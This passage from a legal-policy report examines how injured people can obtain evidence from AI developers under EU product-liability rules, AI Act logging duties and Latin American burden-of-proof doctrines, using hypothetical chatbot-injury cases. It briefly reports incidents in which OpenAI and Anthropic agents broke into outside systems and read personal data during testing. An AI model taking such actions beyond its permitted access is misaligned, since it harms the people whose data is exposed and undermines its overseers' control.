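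The White House went further on October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, when the administration's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the entities involved and the public, and to provide remediation to "any harmed Americans". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The call for remediation also does not cover an Australian whose data an American company's agent has read.

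### Voluntary disclosure and the fear of lawsuits

Both incidents became known because the developers searched their own records and reported what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI could have left old test runs unread, and nobody outside the companies would have known. Some Australian experts called for OpenAI's prosecution in response, and the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct.

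A company watching this might conclude that searching billions of runs mainly produces evidence against it. It could search less, delete transcripts sooner, or have its lawyers direct the search and claim the findings are privileged. The usual argument against concealment, that the victim may discover the truth anyway, is weak here because Services Australia did not notice the breach and the false tip sat unread in a spam folder.

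American aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An injured passenger can still sue. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports an incident and increase it for one that hides an incident, without affecting the victim's claim for compensation.

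That would not remove the fear altogether, since compensation for a large breach could far exceed any fine. The proposed Australian offence could be drafted to ease some of it by counting regular searches of agent transcripts as one of the "reasonable steps". A developer that searched its transcripts would then be safer from prosecution.

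## European Union rules on disclosure and presumed defects

Most courts in the European Union cannot order the broad discovery that gave news publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules make it easier for people injured by a defective product to get evidence, or to win without it. The rules expressly count software as a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write its rules into their own law. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assess this using factors such as how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release.

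The new rules cover products first supplied in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, which left products launched that day under neither law, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which has no disclosure rules or comparable presumptions. Developers release new models so often that this gap should close within a year or two, unless courts treat a new model as an update to an old product.

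A developer may also argue that a chatbot's answers are information and not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The claimant, an Austrian newspaper reader, had suffered a toxic skin reaction after following a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on a sore foot for two to five hours, when the tip should have said minutes. Someone suing over a chatbot can answer that their complaint concerns the software that generated the advice, but courts have yet to decide this point.

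### Getting the evidence under Article 9

Suppose Ana, a student in Zagreb with epilepsy, asks a chatbot released in January 2027 about the side effects of her medicine. It tells her she can safely stop taking the medicine. She stops, and three days later a prolonged seizure leaves her with a brain injury. She used a temporary chat, so the conversation does not appear in her history, but she had sent a friend a screenshot of one answer.

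Article 9 applies once Ana has sued. She must present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim", and the court must then require the developer to disclose "relevant evidence that is at the defendant's disposal". The screenshot, her hospital records and a pharmacy record of when she stopped collecting the medicine should be enough. Without the screenshot, she would have only her own account of what the chatbot told her, which a judge might not find sufficient. A family that knows only that a relative had a chatbot account would probably not obtain disclosure.

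A living user can also request a conversation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month and without a lawsuit. Ana could use it before suing, if the developer still had her chat. But the GDPR does not cover the dead, and it would not give a victim like Suzanne Adams her son's chats.

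Disclosure must be "limited to what is necessary and proportionate", and the court has to consider the interests of third parties as well as the two sides. Ana's conversation, the model version that answered and any safety flags should pass this test easily. A demand for every conversation in which anyone asked about epilepsy medicine would probably be too broad, but her expert might learn nearly as much from the developer's own tests of medical answers, without exposing other users. The developer can also request disclosure, for example of Ana's medical history, if it shows that it needs the evidence to defend itself.

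If the developer is outside the EU, Ana can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This makes it easier to find someone to pay her, but it may not help her get evidence, because an importer might not have access to the developer's logs.

A court can order a party to present its evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner". According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the new rules by the law firm Reed Smith, the party may have to sort and compile the material as well as hand it over. Such an order might have helped the news publishers who, by OpenAI's account, had access to 78 million searchable conversations without knowing it. The firm also warns companies that many member states do not treat messages with in-house lawyers as privileged. In those countries, a claimant might obtain a memo in which the developer's in-house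 lawyer discussed the risk of bad medical advice.

### What the court must presume under Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires the court to presume part of the case in five situations. The table applies them to Ana.

| What the court presumes | When | What Ana would need |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence" | A plausible claim, and a developer that does not produce her conversation |
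| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A rule that applies to the chatbot, and proof that the developer broke it |
| Defect | An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use | Proof that the answer was plainly wrong and that she was injured because she followed it |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect" | Medical evidence that stopping the medicine suddenly can cause such seizures |
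| Defect, causal link or both | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, and shows that it is "likely" | An explanation of why she cannot prove the point, and enough evidence to make it likely |

If the developer defies the disclosure order, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Ana still has to prove that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. The fourth presumption could help her prove causation, but it requires an "established" defect, and a court would have to decide whether a presumed defect qualifies. If it does, a developer that withholds a log risks losing on causation as well. Article 10 does not require proof of intent, which Judge Bloom found lacking in the Tesla case.

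The last presumption is for cases where the developer has disclosed its evidence but the claimant still cannot prove the point. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. Ana's expert could ask the same model version her questions a hundred times and count the dangerous answers. This might show that a defect was likely without explaining the defect.

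The word "likely" helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so likelihood is a much lower standard. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so the word helps them less.

The developer has "the right to rebut" each presumption, perhaps by proving that Ana had stopped taking the medicine a week before the chat. These presumptions concern one product and one injury, so a defendant has something specific to disprove, whereas the Inter-American Court's climate opinion presumed a link between emissions and risks in general.

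Article 10 would be harder to apply to a suicide. Doctors know that stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly can cause seizures, but a family like the Raines would have to persuade the court that suicide is typical of the defect they allege. Other articles would help such a family. A developer cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to the injured person. Another person's act does not reduce that liability either, so under these rules Soelberg's crime would not lower what OpenAI owed his mother's estate if a defect in ChatGPT had also caused her death. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. The developer also escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

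### Objections from business

Lawyers who advise companies worry about the low thresholds. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* points out that claimants could get disclosure with a "plausible" claim and rely on a presumption by showing that a defect was "likely". Disclosure is expensive, so a company might settle a speculative claim to avoid it. But Article 9 requires evidence as well as allegations, and courts in much of Europe make the loser pay at least part of the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative claims.

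The case for the change, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, is that manufacturers' information advantage has long held back claims over sophisticated technology. The law firm CMS reports that a large proportion of respondents to a public consultation before the reform also considered the burden of proof an obstacle. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers are evidence of discontent but don't measure how many good claims had failed.

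Businesses also argue that liability deters investment, which may be a more serious worry for small firms than for OpenAI. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that the new liability matters more than the AI Act for small Austrian businesses that build software. The directive gives them some protection. When a manufacturer uses a small company's software in a product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not recover the cost of a claim from the software company. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. Nobody can yet measure the effect on investment, because the rules have not begun to apply. The European Commission must report on their costs and benefits, and on the availability of insurance, by December 9, 2030.

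### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Developers also fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets, such as the instructions they give a model or the design of a safety filter. Under Article 9, the court can limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but they are not automatically exempt. If the court orders a company to reveal one, the court can take measures to keep it confidential during and after the case, much as an American judge does with a protective order.

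A dispute over a phone contract led the Court of Justice to rule on who decides whether a company must disclose information it claims is secret. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor in an automated assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed that the rest of the information was a trade secret.

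An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and that decision became final. The company still gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, considered the company had done enough. CK sued again. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert for the Vienna court concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. The company would also have to supply scores produced by the same calculation over a one-year period so that she could check the result.

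The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025, that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them an algorithm is not enough, and explaining how different data would have changed the result may be more useful, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

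The company therefore cannot decide for itself what to withhold as secret. The ruling would help someone whom an AI system had turned down for a loan, but it would not apply directly to Ana, since a chatbot's answer to a medical question is not an automated decision about her. As in La Oroya, winning in court did not by itself produce a remedy for CK. More than five years after she won, the courts were still working out what she was entitled to see.

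### Logs that the AI Act requires

Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive does not oblige companies to keep records in case someone sues. If the developer erased Ana's temporary chat after 30 days, it could say it had nothing to disclose. She would then have to rely on the last presumption in the table, with a screenshot as her main evidence.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires companies to keep some records, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 specifies their minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and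 ended, which database the system searched, what data produced a match and who checked the result.

Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company could therefore lawfully delete the logs while the injured person still has at least two and a half years to sue.

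These duties will not cover most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. According to The National Law Review, the high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A second group is AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, kept the wording of the three articles but postponed their application to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

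Once the duties apply, they could strengthen a claim under the directive. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks certain mandatory safety rules, and according to the preamble this applies to products that lack the logging functions EU law requires. It is less clear whether the presumption would apply if a company built the logging function but deleted the logs too early.

### Harms outside the directive

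Article 6 allows compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so distress without a diagnosis is not enough. The article excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for such purposes. Companies cannot claim.

Someone who loses money because of an AI agent but suffers none of these kinds of damage therefore gets no compensation under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

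The preamble also states that discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive. A patient whose medical file an agent had read would have to sue under the GDPR, which provides its own right to compensation. If the agent was still in testing, as in the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents, the developer could also argue that it had never put the product on the market or into service, which is a complete defence under Article 11.

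### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On September 28, 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. National laws allow such claims for a wider range of harms. According to the law firm Wiggin, the directive's two main rules are that courts could order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and that, under certain conditions, they would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output.

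Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who suffer discrimination by AI. Under the withdrawn directive, if an applicant showed that a company had failed in its duty to test its recruitment software for bias, and that this had probably affected her result, the court could have presumed that the failure led to her rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss. The directive would also have let people ask a court for evidence before suing, if the provider had refused to give it to them, and let the court order the provider to preserve that evidence. The Product Liability Directive does not require either disclosure before a lawsuit or preservation orders.

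Companies objected that the presumptions and disclosure could "tilt the balance firmly in claimants' favour", as Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* put it. Others doubted that the EU still needed the proposal after adopting the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also argued that the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across member states. Her argument has some merit, because the proposal set only minimum standards. But without it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, fault-based claims over AI generally fall back on national law, which is about as fragmented.

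On January 21, 2025, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposed AI Liability Directive, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. Three weeks later, on February 11, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025).

The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reports that some lawmakers and member states tried to save the proposal. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared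 on October 6, 2025.

A woman who suspects that recruitment software discriminated against her has some help from EU equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a complete refusal to give information could count against the employer. If the software made the decision alone, the woman could now use the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to ask how it reached that decision.

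Lawmakers resumed the debate over AI liability in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken into outside systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, described the withdrawal of the earlier proposal as "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover testing and development too, which would deal with incidents like the Medicare breach. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give injured people a claim for compensation.

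### Countries that have passed the rules

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany appears to have finished since then. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on December 1 that its new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9. Austria will almost certainly be late, since its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky.

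National laws may differ, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether that is allowed. Some countries are writing new disclosure rules, while others are relying wholly or partly on existing procedures.

A country's delay in passing the rules matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If Ana lived in Vienna and Austria had still not passed the rules when she sued, the court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not contradict that law to create a presumption against the developer. She might have to sue Austria instead for missing the deadline.

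## Claims from Latin America against developers abroad

A claimant in Latin America mostly has to rely on rules that are older and more general than the EU's new ones, which were written with software in mind, and the claim is usually against a company in another country.

Suppose Lucía, a hotel cleaner in Medellín, Colombia, asks a chatbot run by a company in San Francisco which cleaning products she can safely mix. She follows its answer, and the fumes permanently damage her lungs. In hospital, she deletes the chat before anyone suggests she might sue. If the company follows OpenAI's schedule, it will delete its own copy within 30 days.

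Colombia has ratified the American Convention and accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, so a judge in Medellín must take the rule on illusory remedies into account. The Convention does not apply in California, where the courts have the most power over the company.

### Conventionality control

In September 1973 Chilean police shot Luis Almonacid, a teacher and Communist Party member, outside his home. Chile's courts later closed the case under an amnesty that the military government had decreed in 1978. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights condemned Chile for this and said that national judges must exercise "conventionality control", which means checking the laws they apply against both the text of the American Convention on Human Rights and the Court's interpretation of it.

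Later judgments required judges to perform the check even if neither party asks for it, but only within their own powers and rules of procedure. A judge in Medellín therefore cannot use the Convention to give herself the power to search a server in San Francisco, but she can use it to decide how to exercise a power she already has. This matters because, under most Latin American rules on shifting the burden of proof, a judge "may" shift it.

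National courts accept the duty to different extents. Argentina's constitution gives the Convention constitutional rank, yet in 2017 the country's Supreme Court refused to revoke one of its own judgments after the Inter-American Court ruled against it. Brazil's Supreme Court places human rights treaties above ordinary laws but generally below the constitution. Colombia's constitution requires judges to interpret rights in line with the human rights treaties the country has ratified.

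### The CoronApp judgment

A Colombian dispute over access to a pandemic app's source code is more relevant. On August 6, 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui asked the Agencia Nacional Digital, a government agency, for the source code of CoronApp, which the government used to track COVID-19. He also asked for the record of changes between versions. The agency refused in October, arguing that the code could expose users' personal data and that the app was unfinished because it was still changing. When Upegui objected, the agency added that the National Institute of Health held the copyright.

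Upegui then brought a tutela, a fast Colombian procedure for protecting constitutional rights. He argued that source code is a set of instructions and contains no personal data, and that an app already in use could not count as a draft. Two courts rejected his claim in early 2021 because they feared for users' data and thought such a technical subject called for the greatest caution.

Colombia's constitutional court disagreed with both in *Sentencia T-067/25* (February 26, 2025). Under the country's 2014 transparency law, a public body that withholds information must identify the legal exception it relies on and prove that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The authorities had not done this. The judges found that the government could protect the databases separately, for example with passwords and access controls,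 so publishing the code would not expose anyone's data. They also criticised the lower courts for treating technical complexity and doubt as reasons for secrecy.

According to the law firm summary *Algorithmic transparency* (OlarteMoure), the Corte Constitucional ordered disclosure of the code and took wider measures to make the state publish more about the algorithms it uses.

Much of this reasoning would help Lucía if a Colombian judge applied it by analogy. The holder of the information had to justify keeping it secret, just as Dun & Bradstreet could not decide for itself what counted as a trade secret. A chatbot developer might also repeat the agency's argument that its product is never finished, but constant change makes it more important to keep old versions and doesn't justify withholding them. The agency said that by December 2020 less than 6% of the original code remained in CoronApp's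 Android version, so Upegui would have learned little from the current code about the app people had installed in the spring.

Source code would be less useful to Lucía. A chatbot's answer depends mainly on the model's weights and instructions, and nobody can work out from the surrounding program what it told her. She would need the conversation and the model version, and perhaps the developer's tests of safety advice. The Corte Constitucional accepted that a meaningful explanation is sometimes better than the full code, because publishing code can endanger national security or reveal business secrets.

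Upegui's case was also slow. He won more than four and a half years after his request, and more than two and a half years after Colombia ended its health emergency. According to the judgment, the secrecy had deprived him and the public of a timely check on the app. In Paraguay, which has also accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, the digital rights group TEDIC has been going to court since 2018 to get information on the police's use of facial recognition. Judges rejected several of its suits on grounds of national security, according to TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*.

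### Why the ruling does not reach a private developer

Upegui relied on the right to information that the state holds. The transparency law covers public bodies and some private ones, such as companies that perform public functions, but it covers the private ones only for information about those functions. A San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to Colombians is in neither group.

Developers that supply the Colombian state, however, must follow a directive on algorithmic transparency that the country's ombudsman and inspector general issued jointly after the judgment. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the directive requires public bodies to publish information about the algorithmic systems they use and to answer questions about source code with either the code or an explanation. If Lucía had got her advice from a chatbot on a public hospital's website, she could have asked the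 hospital for an explanation, and the hospital could have demanded the details from its supplier.

International standards for companies do not solve this problem. Del Campo (2025), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, points out that the United Nations principles on business and human rights are not binding and leave states with the main responsibility. She sees an advantage in making companies assess their own risks, since they have better tools than outsiders for measuring the effects of their services. But a company's assessment of its own chatbot does not show Lucía what the chatbot said to her.

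The Corte Constitucional might not want to extend its reasoning to private companies either. According to the construction industry association Camacol, in 2026 the court struck down part of a law on opinion polls that required disclosure of the computer code needed to replicate a household poll's sample selection. The same passage covered interviewees' phone numbers, so the two cases are only partly comparable.

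Lucía has some rights against the company itself. A tutela can succeed against a private party when the claimant is defenceless before it, and in 2025 the Corte Constitucional ruled against Meta for closing the Instagram account of the actress Esperanza Gómez. A tutela might get Lucía a copy of her conversation, though it does not normally lead to compensation. Colombia's data protection law also lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The company has ten working days to answer, which can be extended by five, so a prompt request would fall due before a 30-day deletion schedule erased the data. The company may reply that Colombian law does not cover data it processes in California, but Colombia's data protection authority has rejected similar arguments from American technology companies.

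### Placing the burden on the party that has the evidence

Under Colombia's consumer law, a person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. A judge can relax this requirement by applying the dynamic burden of proof, which the Inter-American Court recommended for climate cases. Argentina and Brazil also have versions of it, which differ in the facts they cover.

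| Rule | When a judge may move the burden | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia: General Procedure Code, Article 167 | One party is better placed to prove a fact, for example because it has the evidence or special technical knowledge | Any disputed fact | That party can challenge the decision and must get time to produce its evidence |
| Argentina: Civil and Commercial Code, Article 1735 | One party is better placed to supply the proof | Fault, or whether the defendant took due care | Article 1736 normally leaves causation for the claimant to prove |
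| Brazil: consumer code, Article 6 | The consumer's claim is plausible, or the consumer is at a disadvantage | Facts in a consumer's civil case | The judge decides whether the conditions are met |
| Brazil: Civil Procedure Code, Article 373 | Proof is impossible or excessively difficult for one party, or easier for the other | Any disputed fact | The new burden must not itself be impossible or excessively difficult to meet |

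Article 167 fits Lucía's case closely. The company has the conversation, ran the model and understands how it works, and the code lists each of these advantages as a reason to shift the burden of proof. A judge could require the company to prove what the chatbot answered. Lucía would still have to prove that she mixed the products because of that answer and that the fumes injured her. Her medical records and the containers could help her do so.

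Article 167 is weak because it says only that judges "may" move the burden of proof. In 2016 the Corte Constitucional upheld that wording, rejecting an argument that judges should have to move the burden whenever one side is better placed to prove the facts. Lucía can invoke conventionality control in reply. If the only proof is in the company's systems and the judge still leaves the burden on her, the judge should at least explain how the remedy could establish what happened.

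An Argentine claimant would get less help from the dynamic burden of proof. The judge could make the developer prove that it had tested its safety advice carefully, but that would not establish what the chatbot said or whether anyone relied on it. Argentina's consumer law partly makes up for this by requiring suppliers to submit all the evidence they have.

Brazil's consumer code is the most favourable of the three. Besides the rule in the table, it makes suppliers liable without fault and requires them to prove that a product or service was not defective. It also treats anyone injured by a defective product as a consumer, so it could protect someone in Suzanne Adams's position, who never used the chatbot. In 2021 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice placed a similar burden on banks, which must prove that the signature on a loan contract is genuine if the customer disputes it.

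The limit in Article 373 could protect a company that deleted its record of a conversation early, because the company can say that the judge has given it a burden it cannot meet. This protection makes sense for a small business that lost a file in a flood, but much less for a developer that chose a 30-day retention period, since it would reward the developer for keeping records only briefly. Brazil's 2014 internet law reduces the problem slightly by requiring commercial online services to keep access records for six months and allowing judges to order their disclosure as evidence in civil cases. These records show when someone used a service and from which internet address, but not what the service answered.

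Colombia also has a rule that resembles the EU's first presumption of defect. A claimant can ask the judge to order the other party to produce a document, even before suing. If the claimant shows that the party has the document and the party refuses to produce it without good reason, the judge generally treats the facts it was meant to prove as established. The claimant does not have to prove bad faith. Lucía would have to name the document and show that the company held it. She could do this for her own conversation, but it would be much harder for a safety record that she can only guess exists.

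### Brazil's unfinished AI bill

Brazil may soon have rules specifically for AI. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338 in 2023, and the Senate passed a revised version on December 10, 2024. The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 17, 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

The Chamber has repeatedly put off its vote. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out voting that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). By July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal*, 2026). On October 1 the deputies were still discussing the bill together with 37 related proposals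 (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No vote appears to have followed by early December, when the Chamber passed a different bill, on competition between large digital platforms (Vilanova, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, 2026).

The liability rules changed considerably in the Senate. Alves and Quadros (2026), in *Os desafios da responsabilidade civil na era da inteligência artificial*, describe a scheme that matches the original text. Companies would be liable without fault for damage from high-risk AI systems, and the victim would have to prove only the damage and the causal link. For other systems, the law would presume the company's fault and reverse the burden of proof. They criticise the lack of objective criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. This would have mattered to someone in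 Lucía's position in Brazil, since a general chatbot might not count as high-risk.

The Senate's version mostly refers claims to the consumer code and the civil code. It adds a rule that a judge "shall" reverse the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage, or when the way the AI system works makes proof excessively burdensome. This rule is stronger than Article 373, which gives the judge a choice, and it can cover causation as well as fault. Consumers may gain only modestly, because the consumer code already gives them considerable protection. Those the code does not protect, such as a small firm that loses money because an AI agent misread its accounts, would benefit more.

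The industry federation of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais argues in a study of the Senate's text that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty for companies (FIEMG, 2025). The Chamber could still change the liability chapter, but the bill would then have to return to the Senate.

### Asking a court in California for the conversation

If the company ignores a judge in Medellín, Lucía can ask an American judge for help. A federal law, section 1782, lets a district court order anyone who lives or "is found" in its area to produce documents or testify for use in a foreign proceeding. A foreign court or any "interested person" can apply, and Lucía qualifies because she would be the claimant.

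She does not have to sue in Colombia first. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), AMD wanted documents from its competitor Intel to support an antitrust complaint to the European Commission. The US Supreme Court held that a complainant can use section 1782 when a foreign proceeding is within "reasonable contemplation", and can seek documents that the foreign authority could not itself have obtained. This makes the law unusually useful to people from countries without broad discovery.

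But the Supreme Court also left the decision to the district judge's discretion and listed factors to consider. One is whether the company is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign court can then usually order disclosure itself. In principle, this counts against Lucía. She can answer that a Colombian judge has no practical way to make a company in San Francisco comply, but that argument would be weaker against a developer with staff and assets in Colombia.

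The judge would also ask whether the foreign court wants the help, and whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering evidence. A letter from the judge in Medellín would best answer both questions. Without one, Lucía could point out that Colombian law allows her to ask for this document before suing. Her request would also be narrow, covering only one user's conversation. Because the conversation is her own, she could consent to its disclosure if the company invoked the Stored Communications Act.

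AMD's case shows how much depends on that discretion. The European Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the documents. AMD won there, but the district court then refused its request entirely. Lucía would risk the same result if she asked for every conversation about cleaning products, or for the company's internal emails about safety.

Lucía may not be able to afford to seek the order. She would need a lawyer in California as well as one in Colombia, and American lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to take a case that will end in a Colombian court, where damages for pain and suffering are usually much lower. The company could also contest the order, which could stretch the process from weeks to many months. A Colombian judge can instead send a request under the Hague Evidence Convention, which both countries have joined. The US Department of Justice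 then handles the request in the American courts. This spares Lucía most of the legal fees but is rarely quick.

Neither route by itself would be fast enough to prevent deletion under the 30-day schedule. Lucía should first send the company a letter that describes her injury and asks it to keep the chat and the related safety records. This should trigger the duty to preserve evidence under American law. The letter costs almost nothing, but it only helps someone who sends it within a month of deleting the chat.

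### Choosing a court and collecting the money

Lucía could also sue in California, as the Canadian families did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and discovery would then be part of the lawsuit. The company might ask the judge to send the case to Colombia because the injury, the doctors and most of the witnesses are there. American courts also give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a local one's.

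Such a transfer does not have to leave the claimant without evidence. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued in California over heart valves that a California company had designed and made. California's Supreme Court upheld a decision to suspend the cases in favour of the Scandinavian courts. But the company had agreed to conditions, including making its documents available in Scandinavia at its own expense and paying any final judgment there. If a judge in San Francisco imposed similar conditions on an AI developer, Lucía could sue at home with the records she needs. The conditions might therefore help her more than keeping the case in California.

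If she sues in Medellín, the Colombian courts can probably hear the case, because the injury happened there and the company offered its service there. The company's terms of use may require users to sue in California or go to arbitration. Argentina's civil code does not accept an agreed choice of court in cross-border consumer contracts, and Brazil's consumer code voids compulsory arbitration. In Colombia, the outcome would depend on whether the judge considered the clause abusive.

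Winning in Medellín would not by itself get Lucía paid. A company with no assets in Colombia can ignore the judgment until she takes it to California, whose courts generally recognise foreign judgments for money. They refuse if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or fair procedure, or if the court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. They can also refuse if the judgment conflicts with American public policy. California's law on recognising foreign judgments does not cover orders to hand over documents, so she would still need section 1782 or the Hague treaty for those.

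A foreign court could refuse to recognise a judgment that rests on presumptions. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida refused to recognise a $97 million Nicaraguan judgment for 150 people who said that a pesticide used on banana plantations had made them sterile. Under a special Nicaraguan law for these cases, proof of exposure and sterility created a presumption of causation that the companies could not rebut. The judge considered this contrary to public policy, among other defects, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. A Colombian judgment under Article 167 should be safer, because the company would have had time to produce its evidence and a chance to challenge the decision. Latin American lawmakers who create presumptions for AI cases therefore have good reason to let developers rebut them.

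Lucía would not have to go to California if the developer had assets in her own country, and a large country can also pressure a foreign company in other ways. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide after it failed to name a legal representative in the country, and took money for unpaid fines from the accounts of X and Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X then complied. Those orders came from an investigation into online disinformation, not an injured person's lawsuit, and few judges hearing a claim like Lucía's would cut off a chatbot that millions of people use. A requirement that developers keep a local representative with authority to receive court orders and produce records would help her more.

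## What disclosed records can prove about causation

Suppose the company in San Francisco gives Lucía her conversation, the model version, the safety records and the training data. If the log shows that the chatbot told her to mix the two products, the rest of her case is fairly simple, because doctors know what such fumes do to lungs. The cause of a suicide or a killing is much harder to establish, even with complete records. An expert can rerun the conversation, compare how different groups of users fared, or trace the chatbot's answer to the training data.

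### Running the conversation again

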